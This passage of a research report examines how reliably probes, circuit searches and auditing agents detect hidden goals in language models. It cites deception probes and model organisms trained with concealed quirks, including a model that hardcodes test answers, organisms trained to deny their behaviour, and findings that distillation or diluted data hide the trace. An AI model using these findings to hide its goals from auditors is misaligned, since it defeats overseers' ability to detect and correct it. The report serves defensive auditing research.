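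Palit and colleagues also tested how well depth alone predicts a probe's accuracy in Gemma-2-2B. Their prediction was the average accuracy for all concepts at the same layer. Its rank correlation with actual accuracy was 0.08 overall and 0.59 within concepts (after subtracting each concept's own average). When they instead used 35 statistics about the circuit feeding the probe, such as how much a few features dominate it, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.93. So depth has some effect that concepts share, but the circuit's structure predicts accuracy much better. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.2-1B, where the correlation within concepts was 0.34 and its confidence interval included zero.

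Kumar tested a deception probe at every layer of four Gemma 3 models. The system prompt told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and the probe had to tell the two cases apart. At each model's best layer, the probe's AUC was at least 0.998. Kumar also resampled the data many times to see how much the choice of best layer varied.

| Parameters | Layers in the model | Best layer | 95% interval for the best layer |
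|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 26 | 8 | 7–25 |
| 4 billion | 34 | 33 | 1–32 |
| 12 billion | 48 | 23 | 18–47 |
| 27 billion | 62 | 27 | 9–61 |

The intervals cover most of each network, and the interval for the 4-billion-parameter model does not include the chosen layer. A nearly flat curve would produce this result, because when many layers perform almost equally well, chance decides which one scores highest. Kumar could not rule out a proposal by Boxo and colleagues that deception is clearest about two thirds of the way through a model, but intervals this wide are compatible with many other rules.

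Kumar chose the best layers from the last 70% of each network (the intervals include all layers), since early layers might only reveal which system prompt the model had received. Later layers may reveal it too. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have answered correctly despite its instructions, and in the two models Kumar checked, the probes scored these examples about as well as actual lies. The scan may therefore have located the instruction to lie, which is in the text from the start, like the demographic words in Hai and Li's sentences.

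In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to detect a different target, whether a prompt resembles a safety test or real use. Across 35 open models, the best layer was a median of 46% of the way through the network. The highest AUC was 0.86, at layer 6 of the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B. The best layer thus varies with both the concept and the model, and none of these targets was a hidden goal.

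### The price of choosing the best layer

Scanning every layer and reporting the highest AUC makes an auditor more likely to mistake noise for a signal. With 300 inputs and no signal, the AUC at a single layer exceeds 0.555 about 5% of the time. If 12 layers gave independent results, the highest of the 12 AUCs would average 0.554 on noise, and the auditor would need a threshold of about 0.588 to keep the false positive rate at 5%. With 62 layers, the threshold would be about 0.605.

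Hai and Li measured the same effect by running families of 24 tests on noise. Without any correction, 83% to 95% of the families contained at least one false positive. With their corrected estimate of the noise and a significance level of 0.05/24 for each test, at most 3% did. Every detection in their layer scan remains significant after correction for multiple tests.

Layers of one model share most of their activations, so their errors are correlated, and the scan's false positive rate lies between the rate for one test and the rate for independent tests. An auditor can measure this rate by shuffling the labels, repeating the whole scan, and recording the highest AUC each time. The value that only 5% of the shuffled scans exceed is the right threshold for the real scan.

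Scanning can still be worthwhile. It raises the threshold by about 0.03 in the calculation for 12 layers, while Hai and Li lost up to 0.06 by reading the last layer. Some of that loss may come from picking the highest of several noisy figures.

A layer that does best on familiar data may not do best elsewhere. Kumar trained probes only on ordinary text, then tested them on text in eight unfamiliar styles, including pirate talk and sarcasm. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe at layer 27 had an average AUC of 0.485 on these styles, while a similar probe at layer 34 averaged about 0.92 in a later experiment. Both were nearly perfect on ordinary text. Kumar attributes the difference to the layer, but that may not be the whole explanation. Results for the 4-billion-parameter model also changed between the experiments, in one style from 0.54 to 0.99, and Kumar mentions no change of layer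 there.

Moving to another layer also doesn't correct a badly aimed probe. When probes trained on one kind of deception failed on another, Kumar retrained them at the layer that suited the new kind. This lowered the AUC by an average of 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 in the largest. Using the original probes at the new layer without retraining lowered it more, by 0.089 and 0.161. This suggests that a concept's direction changes from layer to layer, so an auditor who changes layers also changes the angle between that direction and the probe.

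Some researchers avoid selecting a layer after seeing the results. Natarajan and colleagues read layer 20 throughout their study of deception probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes for sabotage and deception, uses sets of six probes at different layers. On validation data, the six linear probes had an average AUC of 0.923 in Kimi K3 and 0.969 in Nemotron-3 Ultra, both large open-weight models. Combining six probes into one score lets the auditor run a single test without choosing a best layer.

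### Heads, feed-forward parts and neurons

Unlike layers, the attention heads within a layer have no inherent order, because they work in parallel and the model adds up their outputs. Swapping head 3 with head 7, along with their weights, leaves every output of the model unchanged. A layer with 12 heads can be numbered in about 479 million equivalent ways, so an auditor who reads head 5 is no closer to a target in head 6 than to one in head 12. The neurons in a feed-forward (MLP) block can also be renumbered without changing the model's outputs.

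To define a distance between components, the auditor has to choose a graph or a similarity measure. The model's wiring is an obvious graph, but it is unhelpful because every component writes to the residual stream and every later layer reads from it, so almost any component is one step from any component in a later layer.

Palit and colleagues' attribution graphs are more informative because they weight the connections. They replaced the feed-forward parts with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder and reproduces a feed-forward part's output as a sum of a few active features. For one prompt at a time, they held the attention weights and other nonlinear steps fixed and calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and finally to a probe's score. They kept the features that accounted for 80% of the effect on that score, and the connections that accounted for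 95% of what remained. An auditor could define the distance from a feature to the target as the length of the strongest path between them.

That distance would depend on the pruning threshold, the prompt and the graph's end point. A different threshold would remove some paths, and a different prompt would give a different graph, although the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues drew some toxicity graphs that ended at the probe's score and others that ended at the model's next word. On average, about 190 features appeared only in the probe graphs, 347 only in the next-word graphs, and 166 in both. An auditor looking for an unknown goal also has no probe at which to end the graph.

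Similarity measures have the same problem. Comparing two neurons by how closely their activations match over a set of texts doesn't measure how near either one is to the target. The natural measure of that distance is the angle between the target's direction and the vector a component writes, so the angle is again the variable that matters.

### Token position

Distance can also be the number of tokens between the position where the target is active and the position the auditor reads. In language models that attend only to earlier tokens, this curve is one-sided too, because activations before the active token can't contain anything about it. Later activations contain the target if an attention head has copied it there. A head can copy across one token or thousands, so the number of tokens in between need not determine whether an instrument can read the target.

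Researchers probe different token positions. Kumar reads the last token of the response, reasoning that the model has fully committed to an honest or deceptive answer by then. Natarajan and colleagues average over the response but leave out its last five tokens, while Nayan and colleagues average over the tokens of the prompt. A probe that reads one position misses a target whose signal never reaches that position, and averaging can dilute a brief signal. These differences are another reason not to expect different studies to find the same best layer.

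### Context length

A longer text gives the target more chances to become active, but it also gives ordinary tokens more chances to score highly by accident. Suppose the target is active on one token and raises that token's score by 5 standard deviations, and the noise is independent across tokens. The auditor uses the highest score in the text. In the second column below, the auditor keeps the threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate for 1,000 tokens. In the last two columns, the auditor resets the threshold for each length to keep the rate at 1%.

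| Tokens in the text | False positive rate, old threshold | Detection, highest score | Detection, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 77% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 60% | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 42% | 1.0% |

A highest-score probe calibrated on short texts would raise false alarms on most texts of 100,000 tokens. Even with a corrected threshold, it would lose nearly half of its detections. An average-score probe would detect almost nothing at any of these lengths.

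*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on long texts. Existing designs generalised poorly. Attention probes, which average over tokens using learned weights, raised too many false alarms on the long texts. The researchers' MultiMax design replaces this weighted average with the highest-scoring token when the probe is in use. Training on long texts would have given similar results but cost more than ten times as much.

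Another of their designs averages scores within a sliding window of 10 tokens and reports the highest average. If a target raises the score by 4 standard deviations on 10 adjacent tokens, the average over that window rises by 12.6 of its own standard deviations. If the 10 active tokens are scattered so that each window contains at most one, the average rises by only 1.3, and a probe that used the highest single-token score would do better. The best window size therefore depends on how the target's activations are spaced, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal can't know.

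### Search effort

None of these variables passes the tests for a substitute for distance.

| Variable | Does detection fall steadily as it grows? | Is its spread known? | Do further readings add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers between instrument and target | No, because the curve is one-sided | No | Little, because layers share most of their contents |
| Steps between components | Depends on the chosen graph | No | Only if the components carry different signals |
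| Tokens between instrument and target | No, because attention can copy across any gap | No | Only if the target becomes active again |
| Length of the text | Yes, for a single brief activation | Yes, because the auditor sets it | Yes, if new tokens give the target new chances |

The auditor can choose a layer but not its distance from a target nobody has found. Changing the layer also changes the strength of the signal and the angle of the probe. Text length does better in the table, but it measures how much the auditor has read, not how close the reading came to the target.

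An auditor can always record which layers, components and tokens the instrument read. These records measure search effort, like the length of a searcher's track, but new layers add much less than new prompts. Reading 1,000 prompts at 60 layers instead of one produces 60 times as many readings, but the target can still become active on at most 1,000 prompts.

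## Circuit analysis: the size of a causal effect

A circuit search changes activations inside the network and records how much the output changes. This measures the effect of every component and connection, and the size of that effect is the obvious candidate to replace distance in a detection curve for circuit analysis.

### How the search works

The search starts with a task. A common one, indirect object identification (IOI), uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, describe the usual procedure:

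1. The researcher pairs each prompt with a counterfactual prompt that calls for a different answer, such as one in which Mary gives John the apple.
2. The researcher chooses a measure of the behaviour, usually the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the counterfactual answer.
3. The model processes the original prompt, but one connection carries the activations it would have on the counterfactual prompt. The change in the logit difference is that connection's effect.
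4. The researcher repeats this for every connection, averages over the prompts, and keeps the connections whose effect exceeds a threshold.
5. As a check, the researcher puts counterfactual activations on every connection outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour survives.

Researchers call the surviving share faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference for the circuit C, the full network N, or the network with every component replaced (∅).

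The counterfactual prompt largely determines what the search finds. If this prompt replaces one name with a random name, the search finds whatever makes the model give the right name a higher probability than a random one. That is a different task from telling Mary and John apart.

Step 3 needs a separate run for each connection, which takes too long on large models. Attribution patching instead estimates each connection's effect by multiplying the change in its activations by the gradient of the logit difference. This scores every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. A more accurate version averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

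### Recovery against effect size

The natural detection function is the chance that the search keeps a connection in the circuit, given the connection's true average effect e. Effects vary from prompt to prompt, so an average over a few prompts can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean for exact effects, and often exceeded the mean for attribution patching.

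If c is the ratio of standard deviation to mean, t is the threshold and n is the number of prompts, the chance of keeping the connection is roughly

P = Φ( √n·(e − t) / (c·e) )

With 25 prompts, this gives:

| True effect, as a multiple of the threshold | Kept, c = 0.5 | Kept, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 29% |
| 1.1 | 82% | 68% |
| 1.5 | over 99% | 95% |

Adding prompts makes the curve steeper, and with 2,500 prompts it is almost a step at the threshold. The step follows from the procedure, as with any curve that plots detection against the instrument's own response. The curve does not show whether the connections that carry out a behaviour have large effects. To find that out, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know.

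### Networks with known circuits

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the circuit is known exactly. The resulting networks don't represent trained ones well because most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench* by training 85 small transformers to follow the circuits of Tracr programs, and one to follow a simplified IOI circuit. Training rewarded a model when swapping activations in a circuit component changed its output as the same swap would in the original program, and penalised it when swaps elsewhere changed the output.

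In these models, components in the circuit had large effects and the others had almost none. Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of the models. The best were ACDC, a 2023 algorithm that tests connections one at a time, and attribution patching with averaged gradients. Their results did not differ significantly. Plain attribution patching did poorly, possibly because the gradients in these models were very small.

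InterpBench's training excludes most of what could make effect size misleading. If a backup component took over from a missing one, the output would no longer change as it does in the original program, which would violate the training objective. InterpBench therefore tests how well a search measures effects when effects are a good guide to the circuit. Each model also performs only one task, unlike a language model, which performs many.

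Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model with a known IOI circuit. They scored each method by its AUC, which is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it.

| Method | AUC on the known circuit |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged between activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, plain | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged between inputs | 0.71 |
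| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 |

The normal model used earlier for probes gives a rough estimate of the recovery rate at a given false positive rate, which the AUC alone does not determine. At an AUC of 0.81, a search that wrongly keeps 10% of the connections outside the circuit recovers about 48% of those inside it. If it wrongly keeps only 1%, it recovers about 14%. In a network with 1,000 connections, 50 of them in the circuit, the 10% setting would return about 24 true connections and 95 false ones. Scores with heavier tails than a normal distribution could give quite different rates.

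The result for exact patching is surprising because exact patching measures the effects that the other methods approximate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effect of removing one connection may not reliably predict the effect of removing several. The first explanation looks incomplete, because noise from too few examples should pull the AUC towards 0.5, not far below it. But the result comes from one small network, where even random scores gave an AUC that differed from 0.5 by 0.06.

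Nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models, so for these models Mueller and colleagues measured how far circuits of different sizes were from perfect faithfulness. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the average distance was 0.02 for exact patching and 0.75 for random circuits. On hard science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the best method did worse, at 0.18. These distances measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, which is weaker evidence than recovering known connections.

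### New prompts, new circuits

Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit searches on 100 random resamples of the same data, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

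The settings of the search matter at least as much. One comparison used a task in which the model had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Two versions of attribution patching returned circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only 3 in common. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts, so the behavioural check gave no reason to prefer either circuit.

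Results conflict on how much circuits change when prompts are reworded. When Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.799. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found much larger differences when they searched for a separate circuit on each prompt. The task was subject-verb agreement, and the prompts followed several sentence templates. In GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

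The two papers may be compatible, because Méloux and colleagues averaged effects over many prompts before choosing a circuit, and did not paraphrase the verb task. Averaging can hide how an effect depends on wording. If a connection has an effect of 1 in half of the templates and 0 in the others, its average is 0.5, and a search with a threshold of 0.6 discards it. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, since nobody can try every template.

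Better scoring can reduce the instability from resampling. Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step. With this weighting, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as before, and often more. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well in a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Neither approach helps with templates the researcher never tried.

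### When one component covers for another

Removing a component that matters can have only a small measured effect, because other components can compensate. Suppose a model scores the right answer 3 logits above the wrong one, and attention head A supplies that whole gap. A later head, B, contributes nothing while A is intact but makes up 80% of any loss in A's output. Removing A then shrinks the gap by only 0.6 logits.

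The last column of the table shows a different arrangement with the same starting preference, in which A adds 5 logits and B always subtracts 40% of what A adds.

| Heads removed | Preference, B as a backup | Preference, B as a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A | 2.4 | 0 |
| B | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

When B is a backup, removing A changes the preference by 0.6 and removing B doesn't change it at all. A search with a threshold of 1 discards both heads, although the model needs at least one of them to prefer the right answer. Removing both has an effect of 3, five times the sum of the separate effects, so effect sizes do not add as sweep widths do. Testing connections in pairs would reveal this backup, but 1,000 connections make 499,500 pairs, and a second backup would require testing groups of three.

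The search does better when B is a counterweight. A's measured effect is 3, which is less than the 5 logits it writes but still above the threshold. Removing B raises the preference by 2, so a search that ignores the sign of the effect also finds B. If B subtracted 90% of A's output instead, A's measured effect would fall to 0.5 and the search would miss it, but B's effect would be 4.5.

Researchers have repeatedly found that when one part of a network is knocked out, other parts compensate, though they disagree about which arrangement is typical. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was knocked out during factual recall, another layer increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same kind of compensation when single attention heads were knocked out across ordinary training text, and describes it as imperfect and noisy.

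Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of it comes from counterweights that are already at work in the undisturbed model. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the effect on the answer. They then changed the signal in those neurons by steps and measured the contribution of 81 other directions. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise, whereas a counterweight should follow a straight line:

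E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the undisturbed model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A counterweight has a negative slope γ. In the table's last column, B has γ = −2 and an "own" contribution of 0.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at two intermediate values fairly well, with R² from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

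This is good evidence that standing counterweights exist and can look like backups, but weaker evidence that true backups are rare, because Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task and selected directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Three of the ten heads also did not fit the law.

Their analysis also shows that effect size depends on how the researcher removes a component. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, and only this difference of 2 indicates which statement is true. Setting the neuron to 5, the midpoint, removes the signal. Setting it to zero, a common way to remove a component, corresponds to λ = −5 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and makes it five times as large. On the false statement it corresponds to λ = 5, which makes the signal five times as large without reversing it. An auditor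 who reports an effect size has to report the replacement value too.

### Strong activation, small effect

A feature's activation strength is an equally poor guide to its causal effect. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They set each active feature of a sparse autoencoder to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed.

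The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps towards the answer. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. The ten features with the largest effects included only three of the ten most active features, but eight of the ten with the highest attribution. Attribution multiplies a feature's activation by the gradient along its direction, so it accounts for how sensitive the answer is to that feature.

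Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the features with the largest effects revealed no interesting intermediate steps. Still, one clear case shows that activation strength and causal effect are different variables. An auditor who read only the most active features would have missed most of the reasoning. A circuit search could also miss a hidden goal that is strongly active at a moment when it doesn't change the next word. The search would measure no effect then, but a well-aimed probe could detect the goal.

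The size of a feature's effect also depends on the question. When Templeton and colleagues asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Lakers feature still had a large effect, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

### Goals that the prompts do not trigger

A circuit search measures differences between a prompt and its counterfactual. If a hidden goal is inactive on both prompts, or equally active on both, swapping activations between them doesn't change the goal's signal, so the search can't detect the goal at any threshold. The auditor needs a prompt that triggers the goal, a similar prompt that doesn't, and an output that differs between them. Dormancy limits the other instruments too, but a probe can detect an active goal even when it doesn't affect the output.

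Even a prompt that triggers a goal may change the output too little for circuit analysis to detect the goal. Wu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, when a prompt changed the output only slightly, the effects were spread over more connections, so a circuit of fixed size captured a smaller share of them. A goal that barely influences the chosen output would be hard to separate from the other influences on it.

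## Behavioural strength and how the goal was trained in

A circuit search works only if the goal changes what the model writes, and the size of that change is one possible measure of detection distance. A goal that shapes most of a model's answers on some subject should produce a large internal signal and be easier for an auditor to find than one that shapes only a few.

Researchers cannot measure the behavioural strength of a goal they have not found, so they study model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour, often called a quirk. They can measure how often the model shows the quirk, then check whether an auditor who does not know about it can identify it.

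### Measuring the strength of a quirk

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, define the quirk expression rate as the fraction of responses to triggering prompts in which the model shows its quirk. One of their organisms has the quirk of mentioning submarines when a conversation turns to military matters. To measure its rate, they gave it 435 military prompts, took one response to each, and had another language model judge whether the response mentioned submarines.

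The rate should be compared with a baseline, because the same model mentioned submarines in 21% of its responses to these prompts before it had the quirk. The rate is also a poor guide to how often a quirk appears in ordinary use. On 1,000 general prompts, the organisms showed their quirks only 0.14% of the time on average, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may rarely see even a quirk with a rate of 75%.

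The measured rate also depends on the prompts and scoring rules. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports a rate of about 71% for two organisms from the same collection that hold false beliefs about baking. Szablewski and colleagues report no rate above 35% for that quirk, probably because the two teams tested or scored the models differently.

Even an agreed expression rate wouldn't determine the size of the internal signal. Suppose a model shows the quirk whenever a signal u, plus random variation with standard deviation 1, exceeds a threshold t. The expression rate is then Φ(u − t), which is 75% whenever u exceeds t by 0.67. One model could have u = 1 and t = 0.33, and another u = 4 and t = 3.33. If u is also the separation a well-aimed probe measures, the probe detects 9% of active inputs in the first model and 95% in the second, at a 1% false positive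 rate. Training can raise the expression rate to the same level by strengthening the signal or by lowering the threshold.

### Equal strength, unequal detection

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether organisms with equal expression rates are equally easy to detect. They built 61 organisms from two language models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. The three quirks were the submarine fixation, a preference for Italian food, and a set of eight false facts about baking cakes, such as that the oven should be at 450°F.

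They used seven training methods. Six of them add the quirk after the model's ordinary training, using one of three kinds of data:

- pairs of responses, from which the model learns to prefer the one with the quirk (direct preference optimisation, or DPO);
- example conversations that show the quirk;
- documents, such as news articles, that convey the quirk indirectly.

Each kind comes in two versions, one with only quirk data and one with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh method mixes preference pairs that show the quirk into the model's original preference training, where they make up less than 2.5% of the examples. Szablewski and colleagues consider this the most realistic method.

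They adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until organisms with the same quirk expressed it at similar rates. In OLMo, the rates were 23% to 31% for the cake facts, 9% to 15% for Italian food and 75% to 81% for submarines. They left the submarine organisms trained on documents out of the main comparison, because a program could often identify the quirk from their ordinary responses alone.

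The main experiments compared each organism with the model it came from, using four techniques. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Activation steering adds the average difference between the two models' activations while the organism generates text, which exaggerates what training changed. The logit lens turns activations from partway through the network into words by applying the model's final output step early. The Jacobian lens is a variant that corrects for changes in representation between layers.

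For oracles and steering, an investigator program that hadn't been told the quirk guessed it from the results, and a second program graded the guess. For the two lenses, a program that had been told the quirk counted related words. This test is easier because it doesn't require identifying the quirk from the words.

The table shows the logit lens results for the submarine organisms built from OLMo. The last column gives the total probability that the lens assigned to submarine-related words, averaged over token positions in the final layer.

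| Training method | Expression rate | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, in original training | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed with other data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The highest reading was 20 times the lowest, and the organism that showed the quirk most often gave the weakest signal. The ranking of training methods varied by quirk, and often by technique and base model. The most consistent result was that organisms made during the original preference training were the hardest or second hardest to detect with oracles and steering.

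When Szablewski and colleagues trained submarine organisms on a newly written set of examples, the quirk was generally harder to detect, even though the organisms expressed it at similar rates. Shuffling the order of the training examples hardly changed the results, which suggests that the differences between methods aren't random variation between training runs. But they tested shuffling only with the cake quirk, which was hard to detect anyway, so the results had less room to vary.

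### Passing a quirk from teacher to student

The largest drop in detection came from distillation, in which one model is trained on another's responses. Szablewski and colleagues used each organism as a teacher and trained a clean copy of the other base model on the teacher's responses. They tuned each student's expression rate to match its teacher's.

With activation oracles, the investigator's average accuracy was 41.1% for directly trained organisms and 16.3% for students of such organisms. These figures average many graded guesses per organism, so they are not the share of quirks found. Among students, accuracy was lowest (5.6%) when the teacher was trained on preference pairs, compared with 21.7% when it was trained on documents and 28.9% when it was trained on conversations.

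Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained model organisms are easy to detect partly because their training text has an unnatural style. A student model learns the quirk from its teacher's ordinary-sounding responses, so it doesn't pick up that style.

This would also explain why expression rate predicts so little. The oracles read activations on prompts unrelated to the quirk, where the organisms almost never showed it. They mostly detected a side effect of training that remained when the quirk was inactive. Two organisms can behave alike on prompts that trigger the quirk and still differ greatly in this side effect on other prompts.

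The results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fit this explanation. Szablewski and colleagues estimated a noise level by scoring organisms for quirks they didn't have. On general prompts, only one of 12 Gemma organisms had more quirk-related features than this noise level, and only slightly more. On prompts about military subjects that didn't mention submarines, all five submarine organisms exceeded the noise level, but an auditor would have to suspect the subject before choosing such prompts. The experiment used one dictionary of 16,384 features at one layer, so a larger dictionary might do better.

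Where results rose above the noise level, oracles and the logit lens worked better on the difference between the organism and the original model than on the organism alone. An auditor of a finished model may not have a version from before it acquired the goal, in which case the detection rates from these comparisons are too high for that audit.

The experiment used harmless quirks and models that may be too small for sophisticated deception. Szablewski and colleagues also never varied the expression rate of one quirk while keeping its training method fixed. They found that quirks with higher rates tended to be easier to detect, but those quirks also differed in subject. The study is therefore good evidence that strength alone doesn't determine detection, but it gives little evidence about how much strength matters when everything else is equal.

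### Does unrelated data hide the trace?

According to Szablewski and colleagues, Minder and colleagues had earlier found that mixing unrelated examples into the quirk data reliably made organisms harder to detect, even with just one unrelated example for every ten about the quirk.

Szablewski and colleagues diluted the quirk examples with an equal number of unrelated ones. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, dilution substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

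Part of the disagreement comes from what each technique measures. Szablewski and colleagues used the logit lens and found that dilution tended to lower detection, as in both pairs of submarine organisms in the table. Wang and colleagues then applied a measurement from Minder and colleagues to OLMo organisms from the same collection. They averaged the difference between an organism and its base model over the first few tokens of 10,000 web passages, turned that average into words, and counted how many were related to the quirk. In four of eight pairs, hardly any of the words were related to it, with or without dilution. The table shows the other four pairs.

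| Organism | Related words, undiluted | Related words, diluted |
|---|---|---|
| Cake facts, documents | 22.5% | 25.2% |
| Italian food, preference pairs | 5.5% | 0% |
| Italian food, documents | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Submarines, conversations | 3.1% | 0.2% |

Dilution removed nearly all of the trace in three of the four pairs, so Minder and colleagues' finding holds up fairly well for the average difference between two models. Activation oracles must also use other information, since their accuracy didn't follow the same pattern.

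Matching the expression rates may explain some of the rest. Unrelated data can weaken a quirk as well as its trace, so Szablewski and colleagues had to add quirk examples to keep the rates matched. For the cake facts, they used about 6,750 quirk examples in diluted preference training, compared with about 2,700 without dilution. The extra examples could restore some of the trace that dilution removed. An experiment without them would measure the combined effect of weakening the trace and the quirk.

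The unrelated data came from a dataset that was about 36% duplicates, so the organisms probably saw some examples repeatedly. This makes the data a poorer imitation of the broad data in real training.

### Larger models and more worrying behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained 56 organisms, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations, secretly favouring Russia's interests, or opposing the regulation of AI. Each organism learned its behaviour from conversations or from documents. The researchers then trained it not to confess, using either ordinary fine-tuning on good answers or KTO, which also uses examples of what not to say.

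The auditor was an AI agent that could talk to the organism and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. Each organism went through 16 audits with each tool.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Helper that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Helper that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
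| Helper that supplies the start of many answers | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three helpers in the table work only with text. The tools that read or changed activations did worse, and how much they helped depended on how the organism was trained.

| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | Change in success with activation tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Ordinary fine-tuning | +6.7 points |
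| Conversations | Ordinary fine-tuning | About 0 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the first group and 22.2% for the last. The rate for a single behaviour could vary much more than this, depending on the tool. When an organism in the first group opposed AI regulation, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits with conversation alone, in 8 with an SAE and in 14 with an activation oracle.

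A tool could also find useful evidence without helping the agent. One organism cheats on programming tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The detection rate from an audit like this therefore depends on both the tool and the agent using it.

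Sheshadri and colleagues measured behavioural strength but didn't equalise it across groups, so stronger behaviour may explain some of the gap between them. Organisms trained on documents also confessed more readily. The experiments with small models showed large differences even when strength was nearly constant, so training history probably explains part of the gap here too.

The success rates are also reported without a false positive rate. An agent that must make ten guesses would make ten even about a model with no hidden behaviour.

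### What else differs at equal strength

Wang and colleagues repeated part of the experiments with small models, rerunning activation oracles and the logit lens on 19 of the OLMo organisms, and got results similar to the originals. They also looked for properties that might explain why some organisms are easier to detect, such as how well each had kept its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation.

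For the logit lens without a reference model, the rank correlation between general knowledge and detection was 0.76, with the average difference between quirks removed. Quirks were easier to detect in organisms that had stayed closer to their base model. Preference training explains most of this correlation, because it preserved general knowledge better than training on conversations or documents and also gave higher detection readings.

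This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. For the submarine quirk, the lens gave less than 0.1% of its probability to related words in every organism, and Szablewski and colleagues put readings this low at or below the noise level. The words counted as related included "rail" and "defenders". The activation oracle results showed no clear relation to any of the properties. Wang and colleagues advise caution because the sample is small.

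Another of their experiments shows how such a correlation can mislead. They examined 80 organisms from a different collection, each with a secret rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Organisms with more general knowledge seemed easier to audit, but the same pattern appeared when the auditor saw only ten of an organism's decisions, which its general knowledge could not have affected. The complexity of the rule caused the correlation, because simple rules are easier to guess and training them into a model does less damage to its general knowledge.

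Wang and colleagues also trained medical organisms from Llama 3.1 8B, each with a bias about patients' sex, age or race, and audited 163 of them. They measured how many of the words from the Jacobian lens related to the bias. For organisms with a racial bias, the lens gave more related words when the organism had kept more medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). For those with a bias about sex, it gave fewer related words when the organism had better conversational ability (correlation −0.40). An auditor therefore can't use a single measure of how natural an organism is to correct a detection rate.

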